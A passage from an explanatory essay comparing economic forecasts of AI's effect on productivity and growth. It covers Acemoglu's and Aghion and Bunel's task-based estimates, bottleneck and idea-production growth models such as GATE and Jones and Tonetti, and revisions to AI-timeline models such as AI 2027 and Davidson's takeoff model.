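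Aghion and Bunel reasonably object that keeping this figure fixed for ten years means assuming AI will get no cheaper to use in that time. Svanberg and colleagues simulated the cost of a whole system falling by 10%, 20% or 50% a year, and the share grows even at 10%. Aghion and Bunel note that computing costs have fallen by about 22% a year, and from these simulations they take a share of roughly 50% after ten years.

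The simulated declines apply to the cost of the whole system, and computing is only one part of that cost. In a separate test, Svanberg and colleagues cut the price of computing from $0.34 an hour to $0.10, about the same as five years of 22% annual declines. This made little difference. Engineering, data and the required accuracy mattered more, but no single change raised the share above 33%. The share reached 49% only when data and computing were free and the engineering team was small.

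Aghion and Bunel's 50% figure therefore holds only if engineers' time and labelled images get cheaper about as fast as computer chips. That may well happen, especially if AI takes over much of the programming, but falling chip prices aren't evidence that it will.

A bigger assumption is that every firm builds its own system. If a single system could do each task for the whole US economy, 88% of the pay would be for work worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vision systems would spread this way soon, because a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancers in ultrasound scans, and because signing up thousands of firms is slow and expensive. Language models are already closer to a shared system. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that language carries over between settings much better than vision does, but they still expect many firms to need costly customisation.

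The same research group has since revised its vision estimate in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which models firms as choosing how much of a task to automate instead of all or nothing. High accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so firms often do best by automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. The group estimates that if firms build their own systems, the work worth automating accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks. This figure again rises sharply if firms can share a system, and the group expects the overall figure to be considerably larger once language models are included.

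With Acemoglu's other three numbers, a share of 11% would give 0.03 points a year and 88% would give 0.27. The two shares come from largely the same researchers, and most of the eightfold difference between them depends on who pays the fixed costs. The formula treats *P* as a parameter, but its value comes from a model whose assumptions about firm size, system design and prices don't appear in the formula.

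In both forecasts, *P* and the savings figure that follows it also describe different uses of AI. Svanberg and colleagues asked when a machine could profitably *replace* the person doing a task, but the savings come from trials in which people kept doing the work with AI's help. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its analysts doesn't face a seven-figure engineering bill, so the right *P* for that kind of saving is probably higher than 23%.

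### The saving on each task

The third input contributes least to the gap and is the easiest to reconstruct. It is based on three trials, and the two forecasts differ in which trials they include and which result they use from one of them.

Noy and Zhang (2023) found a productivity gain of 40% for professionals doing writing and analysis with ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) studied customer service staff at one US firm. The staff's productivity rose by 14% at first and, as Aghion and Bunel read the results, by about 25% once they were used to the tool. Peng and colleagues (2023) found a gain of 55.8% for programmers.

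Acemoglu leaves out the programmers because their task was too narrowly defined, and averages 40% and 14% to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel include all three results, but their average of 40% can be reproduced only with the later, higher figure for customer service. Starting from Acemoglu's 27%, adding only the programmers would raise the average to 37%, and updating only the customer service figure would raise it to 33%.

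(A small error also runs through this step. Somebody who produces 25% more per hour needs 20% less time for each unit of work, not 25% less, so treating productivity gains as cost savings exaggerates them somewhat.)

Either choice is defensible. Writing one small program from a clear description isn't much like a programmer's normal week, and the first month with a new tool isn't much like the following ten years. More trials could settle which choice is better.

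Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points. The highest assumes 68% exposure, which is Pizzinelli and colleagues' figure for the United Kingdom, and a profitable share of 80%, which requires the cost of AI systems to halve every year. The 0.68 points that Aghion and Bunel's abstract calls the "median estimate" is the result of one chosen set of inputs, not the middle of a distribution.

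### Later versions of the formula

Changing only the exposure figure in Acemoglu's formula, from 19.9% to Arnon's 40%, gives a gain of 1.4% over ten years, close to Arnon's Penn Wharton forecast of 1.5% by 2035. The 40% is a share of labour income, and Cunningham notes that Arnon assumes the share of GDP is the same. The rest of Arnon's model mostly affects when the gain arrives.

Antonin Bergeaud applied the formula to the euro area in a 2024 paper for the European Central Bank. Misch and colleagues at the IMF applied it to 31 European countries in 2025, pooling several published measures of exposure and using regressions to predict how far AI would spread in each country. They estimate a productivity gain for Europe of about 1% over five years, which per year is three times Acemoglu's figure for the US. They also found that European rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could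 reduce the gain by more than 30% if those rules halved exposure in the work they cover.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated the formula's inputs from its own usage data in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Claude estimated how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would take an average of about 90 minutes without AI and 80% less time with it. Applied to the whole economy, this implied that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade.

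In a March blog post in *AI Economics*, adhikars11 (2026) puts Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates into Hulten's formula and traces the gap mainly to the gain per task, which is 27% for Acemoglu and 80% for Anthropic. Acemoglu's figure comes from trials in which researchers compared workers who had an AI tool with workers who didn't. Anthropic relied on an AI's guess at how long each task would have taken without help. People had chosen to bring those tasks to the AI, presumably because they expected it to help.

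The first estimate also assumed that Claude succeeded. Anthropic published success rates in January 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that when businesses sent Claude requests through their own software, it succeeded at about 60% of tasks under an hour and about 45% of tasks over five hours. In ordinary chats, where people can correct Claude as they go, success fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, and Anthropic estimated that it would stay above 50% for tasks of up to about 19 hours. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report, gives the revised estimate as 1.2 points a year, two-thirds of the original.

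The discount for failed attempts shouldn't be applied to Acemoglu's 27% or Aghion and Bunel's 40%. The trials behind those figures measured everything workers got done with the tool, so failed attempts had already lowered the results. Anthropic had to add a fifth number to the formula because its own third number didn't include failures.

Anthropic also adjusted for bottlenecks, where slow tasks hold up faster ones. For example, a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has to wait for the court date. This adjustment can't be made by changing *E*, *P*, *L* or *λ*. It requires an elasticity of substitution, which Hulten's formula doesn't contain.

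The usage data also provide a rough check on exposure. Business Data Solutions reports that by November 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. That works out to at least 12% of the tasks in an average job. This figure is better compared with Acemoglu's 19.9% for exposure than with the 4.6% of GDP he expects AI to affect over ten years (0.199 × 0.23), because a task counts if enough people anywhere brought it to Claude, even if most workers in the job never do. Since the 12% is a minimum, it is consistent with exposure estimates of both 19.9% and 60%.

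### Links between industries

The OECD model changes the structure by including industries that buy from one another, so when AI makes accountants cheaper, every firm that hires accountants saves money too. The model also allows for the **Baumol effect**: as an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, and people may spend a smaller share of their income on it. The economy's average productivity growth then depends more on the industries that aren't improving.

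Suppose, as an invented example, that people spend half their money on each of two industries, and AI makes the first one 20% more productive. Total output rises by 9.5% if people continue to divide their spending equally, and by 9.1% if they consume the two products in fixed proportions, which is the case where the slow industry holds back the total the most. The structure hardly matters for a gain of this size, but it matters much more if AI makes the first industry ten times as productive. Output then rises by 216% with equal spending but by only 82% with fixed proportions.

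Economists who expect AI to raise productivity by a few percent can therefore share a simple formula without worrying much about its form. But anyone who expects gains of several hundred percent has to decide how easily one product or task can replace another, and that decision may matter more than any of the four inputs.

The OECD's results fit this pattern. Its range of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year lies well inside the range that Aghion and Bunel got by changing the simple formula's inputs. According to the abstract reproduced in *奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025), a post on a Japanese economics blog, a later version of the OECD paper gives 0.3 to 0.9 points, which is also inside that range. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) have since extended the work to the G7 countries and estimate 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth.

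The OECD economists also used their own assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI, so their estimates differ from Acemoglu's because of both model structure and parameter choices. Most of the difference probably comes from the parameter choices, since reallocation matters little when gains are small.

### What the formula leaves out

In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity in four ways: by automating more tasks, helping people with the tasks they still do, improving tasks that machines already do, or creating new tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through all four. The four numbers in the formula cover only the first two.

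The formula also takes the list of tasks as given, and the history of electricity suggests that this could be a serious omission. Aghion and Bunel describe how early factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with one central shaft driving rows of similar machines. Connecting the shaft to an electric dynamo changed little. The large gains came in the 1910s, when small motors allowed factories to place each machine wherever the work needed it, which led to the assembly line. An economist in 1900 who multiplied the share of work that used power by the saving on power would have missed most of this. (Svanberg and colleagues mention the same precedent and say that they don't attempt to model such changes.)

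Acemoglu also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up science. He argues that AI may eventually transform research, but probably not soon enough to have a large effect on productivity within his ten-year horizon. Leaving out the research term therefore amounts to estimating it at roughly zero, which someone could dispute with evidence about how AI is changing research.

Aghion and Bunel leave out the same term for a different reason. They expect AI to produce new ideas and raise growth permanently, but they consider the effect too hard to quantify. They therefore say 0.68 may be a lower bound, though they warn that a few dominant technology firms could keep out competitors and reduce the gain. Acemoglu thinks 0.07 may be too high, because the trials mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and later gains will have to come from harder ones. Acemoglu's expectations and those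 of Aghion and Bunel are therefore probably further apart than their published estimates, which differ by a factor of ten.

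## Growth models with different structures

No inputs to Acemoglu's formula can produce growth of 18% a year. Suppose AI could do every task in the economy, every firm found it worth paying for, and the labour cost of every task fell to nothing. With labour's share of costs still at 0.57, the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. After that the gain would stop, because a cost can fall to zero only once. (The formula works only for small savings, so the 57% isn't a serious forecast, but it does show how low the ceiling is.)

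Growth can continue at 18% or 30% a year only if machines take over more tasks each year and people can keep building more of the machines that replace workers. In some models, AI also produces ideas, which raise the productivity of everything else. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many of these models in a common notation. It describes AI that takes over production as letting capital "self-replicate", and AI that produces ideas as letting it "self-improve".

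### Machines that replace workers

People can add machines much faster than they can add workers. A workshop with ten carpenters benefits a lot from its first ten saws and hardly at all from its hundredth, so the number of carpenters eventually limits its output. If machines can do everything the carpenters do, that limit disappears. Twice as many machines make twice as much furniture, and some of the income pays for more machines.

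Korinek and Suh's 18% comes entirely from this process. Once machines can do every task in their model, long-run growth is

$$g=sA-\delta=0.56\times0.5-0.10=0.18$$

where *A* is what a unit of capital produces in a year, *δ* is the share of capital that wears out, and *s* is the share of output that people save and invest.

The 56% saving rate follows from Korinek and Suh's assumption that a household plans its saving to get the most out of its consumption over time. Capital in the fully automated economy earns 40% a year after depreciation, so the household saves a lot. The same published parameters imply that the economy starts with a saving rate of only about 22%. If people kept saving 22% after full automation, growth would settle at about 1% a year. They would probably save more if capital earned 40%, but Trammell and Korinek note that the saving rate in developed countries has been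 roughly constant for about a century.

None of the numbers in this equation describes AI, so growth settles at 18% whether full automation takes 20 years, as in the baseline AGI scenario, or five, as in the aggressive one. Someone who fully accepts that AGI is coming could still get growth of only 8% by assuming that a unit of capital produces 0.3 a year instead of 0.5, even though the household would then save a slightly larger share of output.

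### Bottlenecks between tasks

As long as people still do some of the tasks, growth also depends on how much those tasks hold back the rest. Economists usually combine tasks with some version of this equation:

$$Y=A\left[\int_0^1 X_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*Y* is output, *X<sub>i</sub>* is how much of task *i* gets done, and *A* is the general level of productivity. The tasks lie on a line from 0 to 1, so a stretch of length 0.3 is 30% of all tasks, and the integral adds up their contributions. *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When *σ* is below 1, a shortage of any group of tasks limits output, however much of the others gets done.

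Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, let machines do a share *β* of the tasks. (This is the same Philippe Aghion who later used Acemoglu's formula to forecast 0.68 points a year.) With capital *K* spread evenly over those tasks and labour *L* spread evenly over the rest, output is

$$Y=A\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\beta)\left(\frac{L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

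Now suppose the machines' tasks become free, so that *K* is in effect unlimited. With *σ* below 1, the exponent on *K* is negative, the first term shrinks to zero, and what remains is

$$Y=A\,L\,(1-\beta)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

If people originally did every task, output was *AL*, so the last factor is the number of times output multiplies.

| Share of tasks that become free | *σ* near 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.61 | *σ* = 0.8 | *σ* = 1 or more |
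|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 32 | No limit |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | About 350 | 100,000 | No limit |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | About 120,000 | 10 billion | No limit |

With *σ* near 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. Making half of them free doubles output, because each remaining task gets twice as many workers. At *σ* = 0.5, output quadruples because the free tasks can also partly make up for the scarce ones. Output rises 32-fold at 0.8, and at 1 or above the free tasks alone can raise it without limit. If the displaced workers couldn't switch to the remaining tasks, the finite figures in the first row would be half as large.

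The same equation can therefore describe an economy that AI makes twice as rich or one whose output has no upper limit, depending on the value of *σ*. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War while economic growth hasn't sped up, which is a reason to think *σ* is below 1.

Still, *σ* explains little of the difference between the published forecasts, because modellers mostly choose similar values. Korinek and Suh use 0.5 in all four of their scenarios. *GATE*'s default is about 0.61. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) uses 0.66 to study when governments could pay for large transfers out of AI profits. With half of all tasks free, these values give ceilings of 4, 5.8 and 7.7. *GATE*'s equations don't allow values of 1 or more, because Epoch AI built the model to study bottlenecks. Its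 users can therefore change how tight the bottlenecks are but can't remove them.

The formula also converts a pace of automation into a growth rate. If machines take over a constant share *θ* of the remaining tasks each year, and investment keeps up, output eventually grows by about *θ*/(1−*σ*) a year. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, *θ* is 1% and *σ* is 0.5, so output grows 2% a year. A *θ* of 9% would give 18%, the most that saving in their model can support, even though some tasks would always remain for people. Different speeds of automation can therefore produce both the low and high growth rates, without different equations or AGI.

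### AI that produces ideas

So far *A* has been constant. Aghion and colleagues also apply the task equation to research:

$$\dot A=A^{\phi}\left[\int_0^1 X_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*A* now stands for the stock of useful ideas, and *Ȧ* is how much it increases in a year. *X<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of research task *i* that gets done, such as analysing data or running experiments, and *σ* is the elasticity between research tasks. The exponent *φ* describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If *φ* is 1, a constant research effort makes the stock grow by a constant percentage. If *φ* is 0, the same effort adds the same amount every year, so percentage growth slows. If *φ* is below 0, the same effort adds less every year, because researchers have already found the easy ideas.

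If people still do some of the research, but machines take over a share *θ* of the remaining research tasks each year, ideas eventually grow at the rate

$$g_A=\frac{\theta/(1-\sigma)+n}{1-\phi}$$

where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Suppose *θ* is 1%, *σ* is 0.5 and the number of researchers is constant. Ideas then grow by 4% a year if *φ* is 0.5, by 2% if it is 0, and by 1% if it is −1.

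If machines do all the research, capital replaces researchers in the equation, which becomes *Ȧ* = *KA<sup>φ</sup>*. Better ideas raise output, part of that output pays for more machines, and those machines produce more ideas. With any *φ* above 0, output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date, which Aghion and colleagues call a singularity.

That date can be a long way off. In a simplified version, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to *A<sup>φ</sup>*. If growth starts at 2% a year and *φ* is 0.5, growth takes 50 years to reach 4% and another 50 to become infinite. If *φ* is 0.1, it takes 500 years to become infinite. Two economists could therefore disagree about whether growth will eventually explode and still make similar forecasts for 2040.

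The evidence on *φ* weighs against an explosion. Aghion and colleagues cite research suggesting that new ideas are getting harder to find, which implies a low or negative value. Part of the reason may be that human brains are limited and each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. AI might not have that problem. But if researchers are using up a limited supply of good ideas, searching better would not add to that supply.

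Bottlenecks matter in research too. If *σ* is below 1, the singularity requires machines to do every research task, but if *σ* is exactly 1, automating part of the work can be enough. For example, if output is proportional to the stock of ideas and *φ* is 0, growth explodes once the automated shares of production tasks and research tasks sum to more than 100%. Korinek and Suh derive a similar threshold in an extension of their model, but they set *σ* to 1 there to keep the algebra manageable, whereas their main simulations use 0.5. Their extension is therefore weak evidence that partly automated research could cause explosive growth in an economy where *σ* is below 1.

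### Four models and their results

The model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes more of these processes than the other models and produces the slowest acceleration. Charles Jones also co-wrote the 2017 paper. The 2026 model includes bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", and automation of both production and research. It can reach a singularity, but output per person is only 4% higher after 20 years than it would have been with constant growth, and 19% higher after 40 years.

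| Model | What it includes | Main settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Automation at a pace the modeller sets, capital, and in some versions ideas | *σ* below 1; a constant share of the remaining tasks automated each year | Steady growth of about 2% a year in an illustration; a singularity if machines do all research and *φ* is above 0 |
| Korinek and Suh | Automation at a pace the modeller sets, and capital; ideas only in an extension | *σ* = 0.5; 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year, or all tasks within 20 or 5 years | 2% a year, or 18% after full automation |
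| *GATE* | Automation that depends on investment in chips and AI research, plus other capital; no other new ideas | *σ* of about 0.61; AI can eventually do every task | 23% growth in 2027 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation of production and research as machines improve | *σ* below 1; other settings based on US history | Output 4% higher after 20 years and 19% higher after 40 |

An extra 4% over 20 years is about 0.2 percentage points a year, slightly more than Arnon's 0.15 for the next decade and slightly less than the bottom of the OECD's range. The comparison is rough because Jones and Tonetti measure the gain against a path that already includes automation at its past pace. Still, a model in which growth can explode can give nearly the same medium-term forecast as a formula without feedback.

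Two differences probably account for most of the gap between this result and GATE's. Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from the past 70 years of US data, while GATE derives it from computing power. In GATE, the economy invests in chips and in hardware and software research. Larger training runs let AI do more tasks, and the remaining computing power runs "digital workers" whose output pays for the next round of investment. Forecasters have reason to prefer the historical pace if they think AI will spread through the economy much as tractors and computers did, but perhaps not if they think AI is a new kind of technology.

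The other difference is structural. In Korinek and Suh's model, a machine can't do a task at all until it can do it as well as a person, so each newly automated task brings an immediate gain. Jones and Tonetti let machines improve gradually at every task. Firms switch from people to machines when the two cost the same, so switching itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards and builds up over decades, because machines continue to improve faster than people, by at least 5 percentage points a year in the historical data. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, nearly all their TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

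They also simulate three long-run futures. In one, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. The third lies in between. Output per person differs little among the three for the first 75 years. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the futures with and without full automation diverge within two decades. But Korinek and Suh's scenarios also differ in the speed of automation, so we can't tell from this comparison whether speed or the endpoint matters more.

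(Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated at different dates, and they describe this as the weak link in their own results.)

### Sensitivity analyses

The GATE paper distinguishes uncertainty about parameters from simplifications in the model's structure, and warns that varying the parameters can't fully address the simplifications. When GATE was released, Epoch AI reported that automation in the model raised growth to between 2 and 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or about 6% to 60%.

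Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tested how robust the fast growth is. In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50 to 70%. Making the bottlenecks much tighter usually didn't prevent explosive growth.

They then switched on three optional features. One makes investors act as if research had much lower returns than it does. Another makes them believe there is a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from moving out of automated tasks. With all three on, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

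The bottleneck formula makes the first of these results less surprising. At GATE's default *σ*, making 30% of tasks free could raise the combined output of all tasks about 2.5-fold, equal to five years of growth at 20%. Even with *σ* near 0, output could rise 1.4-fold, equal to about two years of growth at that rate. So if AI learns to do 30% of tasks within a few years, and there is enough computing power to use it everywhere, growth will be fast for a while at almost any value of *σ*. The assumption that needs testing is that AI will learn to do those tasks so soon.

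GATE's published tests also never vary its most important assumption, that AI eventually becomes able to do every task. The uncertainty feature changes only what investors believe about this.

GATE's investment figures are easier to check against reality. In the default simulation, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project had promised. Making research look less profitable hardly changed the figure, and adding investor uncertainty lowered it only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause of the mismatch, but they treat it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The mismatch is at least as good a reason to doubt the model's timing, since the simulated 23% growth in 2027 depends on investment that never happened.

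Some of GATE's apparent sensitivity may come from its software rather than its economics. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the program searching for the best investment plan can fail in certain parameter ranges, and advises users to change the settings slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

Wossnig's Sobol analysis of an automating economy is mainly about who receives the gains, not how fast output grows. The model follows individual households, some of which consistently earn higher returns on their savings than others. Wossnig finds that the spread of those returns is the main driver of wealth inequality and matters more than how strongly rich households respond to a wealth tax by sheltering money or moving it abroad. However, the model's results come from only 10 to 12 random runs, and Wossnig warns that the sensitivity indices for the tax responses are imprecise.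 A low index for tax avoidance could therefore partly reflect noise.

In an earlier version of the model, output grew explosively. Wossnig fixed this by replacing the investment rule with one under which people save much more of their income from capital than of their wages. A Sobol analysis of either version would have varied only the numbers in that version's equations, so it would have missed the very large effect that changing the rule had on output.

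### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could make growth about ten times faster, a change similar in scale to the Industrial Revolution. They give three reasons why it might.

Their first reason is increasing returns. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output even without new ideas, and the extra workers will also produce some ideas, so output more than doubles. Human populations don't grow just because output does. An AI workforce could, because people can spend the extra output on building more of it, which would raise output again. The second reason is that an AI workforce could expand very quickly, which might be enough even without increasing returns, as in Korinek and Suh's model. The third is that automating many tasks in a short period would cause a large jump in output. If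 half of all tasks became free over ten years, the bottleneck formula with GATE's *σ* would allow growth of about 19% a year for that decade.

They weigh nine objections to this, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and the possibility that automation will be slow. They argue that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

The later models partly support them on bottlenecks. Suppose society reserves 1% of tasks for people, perhaps including some of what judges and priests do. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, output could still rise to about 1,100 times its starting level before those tasks stopped its growth. Jones and Tonetti's result is a stronger objection because it concerns the coming decades. If people still do many tasks and automation continues at its historical pace, growth accelerates slowly, though it could still eventually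 explode.

Inputs in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, raise a similar question of timing. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input that accounts for 10% of output, growth eventually stops. But in a fully automated economy with such an input, each doubling of the capital stock lowers the return on capital by only about 7%, so the economy could double many times before growth stops. A forecaster who expects the fixed share to be much larger than 10% would reasonably worry more about this limit.

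Regulation is harder to model. Erdil and Besiroglu say high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted for reasons that include the strength of the regulatory response, the pace of automation, the economic value of superhuman abilities, and inputs such as land, energy and capital. Trammell and Korinek report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the probability of at least a tenfold acceleration in growth at about 50% if AGI arrives this century.

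Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't personally forecast its headline growth and expects a much slower start. On an Epoch AI podcast, a colleague called Erdil's timelines the most conservative at the institute. Erdil's median estimate on the podcast was that US growth would not exceed 5% a year for about another 30 to 35 years. This is consistent with a 50% chance of explosive growth after AGI, because the doubt is largely about when AI will be able to do the work.

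Potlogea and Ho, who also worked on GATE, call its projection of 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". They also think it is a mistake to be nearly certain either way about whether growth could exceed 30% a year this century. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* could hardly believe the 23%, while Ryan Greenblatt, in a review published by Epoch AI, found even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the takeoff Greenblatt considered most likely.

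## Models of when AI will automate its own research

In Aghion and colleagues' research equation, growth can explode once machines do all the research, but the equation doesn't predict when that will happen. Another group of models forecasts when AI will take over the work of the companies that develop it, starting with programming, and how quickly AI will improve afterwards.

Forecasters often revise these models and usually publish what they changed, so the revisions can show whether a forecast moved because of the model's structure or its parameters. If a forecaster keeps the equations and updates only the parameter values, any change in the forecast comes from those values. If the equations change too, the forecaster can report how far each change moves the predicted date.

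### The AI 2027 model and the shape of its curve

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 along with the models behind it. The simpler of its two timeline models extrapolates the **time horizon** of AI systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds about 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The model projects the horizon forward until it is long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

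The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The horizon grows exponentially if every doubling takes the same time, and *superexponentially* if the doublings get shorter. In this illustration, both curves start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, but on the superexponential curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time since the start | Growth with a constant doubling time | Growth when each doubling is 10% shorter |
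|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.3-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 2 years | 40-fold | 150-fold |
| 3 years | 256-fold | About 40,000-fold |
| 3 years 9 months | About 1,000-fold | Infinite |

After one year, the curves would be hard to tell apart with noisy data. After 45 months, the second curve reaches infinity, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. A forecaster who chooses that curve therefore sets an upper limit on the date before estimating either of them.

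A physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) addresses the main objections: that the superexponential curve had little support from theory or data, that the model fitted the past badly, and that many other curves fitted METR's data but gave very different dates.

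The group agreed with the last point and blamed the poor fit to the past mostly on a bug in how the model calculated AI's contribution to research. Fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder (the date by which the model gives a 50% chance that one exists) by about nine months. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

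The group admitted that its original argument about the curve's shape was underdeveloped, but it now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more than the original 45% weight. One reason is that an AI much more capable than people could do any task a person can, however long, so its horizon would be infinite. Only a superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon with a finite amount of computing power. The other reason is that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

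The first argument supports a bend in the curve at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or how sharp it will be. It also depends on measuring tasks by how long people take. Someone who thinks of a long horizon as a large number of steps has no reason to expect it to become infinite, and the AI Futures Project found that some of its disagreements with critics came from this difference in definition. (After the bug fix, the superexponential curve fitted past data better and the exponential one fitted it worse. The group called this luck, because it hadn't checked the fit before publishing.)

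### The December 2025 revision

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced these models, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than they did. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

To find out why the dates differ, the group compared the two versions using the median parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters. The old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 with a superexponential curve and in September 2028 with an exponential one. The new model predicts one in December 2031. Four changes explain the five-year gap between the January 2027 and December 2031 dates. The right-hand column sorts them into structure and parameters.

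| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year | Parameters |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year | Parameters |
| Less effect from AI's help with research before coding is fully automated | About 2 years | Mostly structure, partly a bug |
| Computing power for experiments as an input to research | About 1 year | Structure |

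The third row combines two corrections. In the old model, the modellers had unknowingly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would also grow twice as fast permanently. In Aghion and colleagues' notation, this sets *φ* to 1. With *φ* below 1, a permanent doubling of research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. If *φ* is 0 and effort otherwise keeps growing as before, software ends up about twice as efficient as it would have been, and its efficiency growth returns to the old rate.

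The other correction reduces the speed-up from AIs that are only part of the way to a superhuman coder. The old model measured progress in **effective compute**, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. It assumed that an AI halfway there, counting in factors of ten, would give the square root of the eventual speed-up. If a superhuman coder made research 16 times as fast, the halfway AI would make it four times as fast. About half of the reduction came from fixing the bug, and the rest from replacing the group's original choice of curve.

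By this count, structure accounts for about three of the five years, minus the bug's share. The count is rough because the old equations could have represented diminishing returns as a value of *φ*, which would make the correction a parameter change. Only the change in the last row clearly required a new term, because the old model had none for experiments. The group also gives a single figure for each change, so its breakdown doesn't show how much the changes interact.

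When a model's output changes by five years, the forecaster's own estimate may change by much less. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, because Lifland already suspected that the models had unknown faults. In December 2025, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for a slightly easier milestone, an "automated coder" that could replace an AI project's entire coding staff.

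Several newspapers reported a bigger reversal. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that *The Guardian* and others compared the old *mode*, the year the forecasters thought most likely, with the new model's output at median parameter values. They also attributed the website's default forecast to Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's main forecasters, although it used Lifland's parameters.

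Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts can be compared consistently using their median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. Both medians had moved far more in earlier years. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, and Kokotajlo's went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020. Most of that earlier movement happened before the AI Futures Project had built any of these models.

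### Davidson's model with newer numbers

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, kept the same equations while its parameter values changed. It starts from an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to train AGI, based on comparisons with the human brain. It then divides AI research and development into many tasks. AI contributes more to the research as effective compute rises from the level at which AI can do 20% of these tasks to the level at which it can do all of them. The research makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns, and this raises effective compute further.

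With Davidson's original settings, the model put AGI in 2040. Computing power and software have improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model to reflect this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, which estimates the requirement for AGI in the same way, gives 2034 with its median parameter values.

New numbers therefore moved Davidson's forecast by about ten years, compared with roughly three years from the structural changes in the AI Futures Project's model. This doesn't make numbers three times as important. Davidson's settings had two more years to go out of date, during a period of very fast investment, while the AI Futures Project revised its model after eight months. The two revisions also went in opposite directions, so by the end of 2025 models that had started more than a decade apart were all giving dates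 within a few years of 2030. (They weren't forecasting quite the same thing. Full automation of coding should come before AGI.)

### Two forecasters using one model

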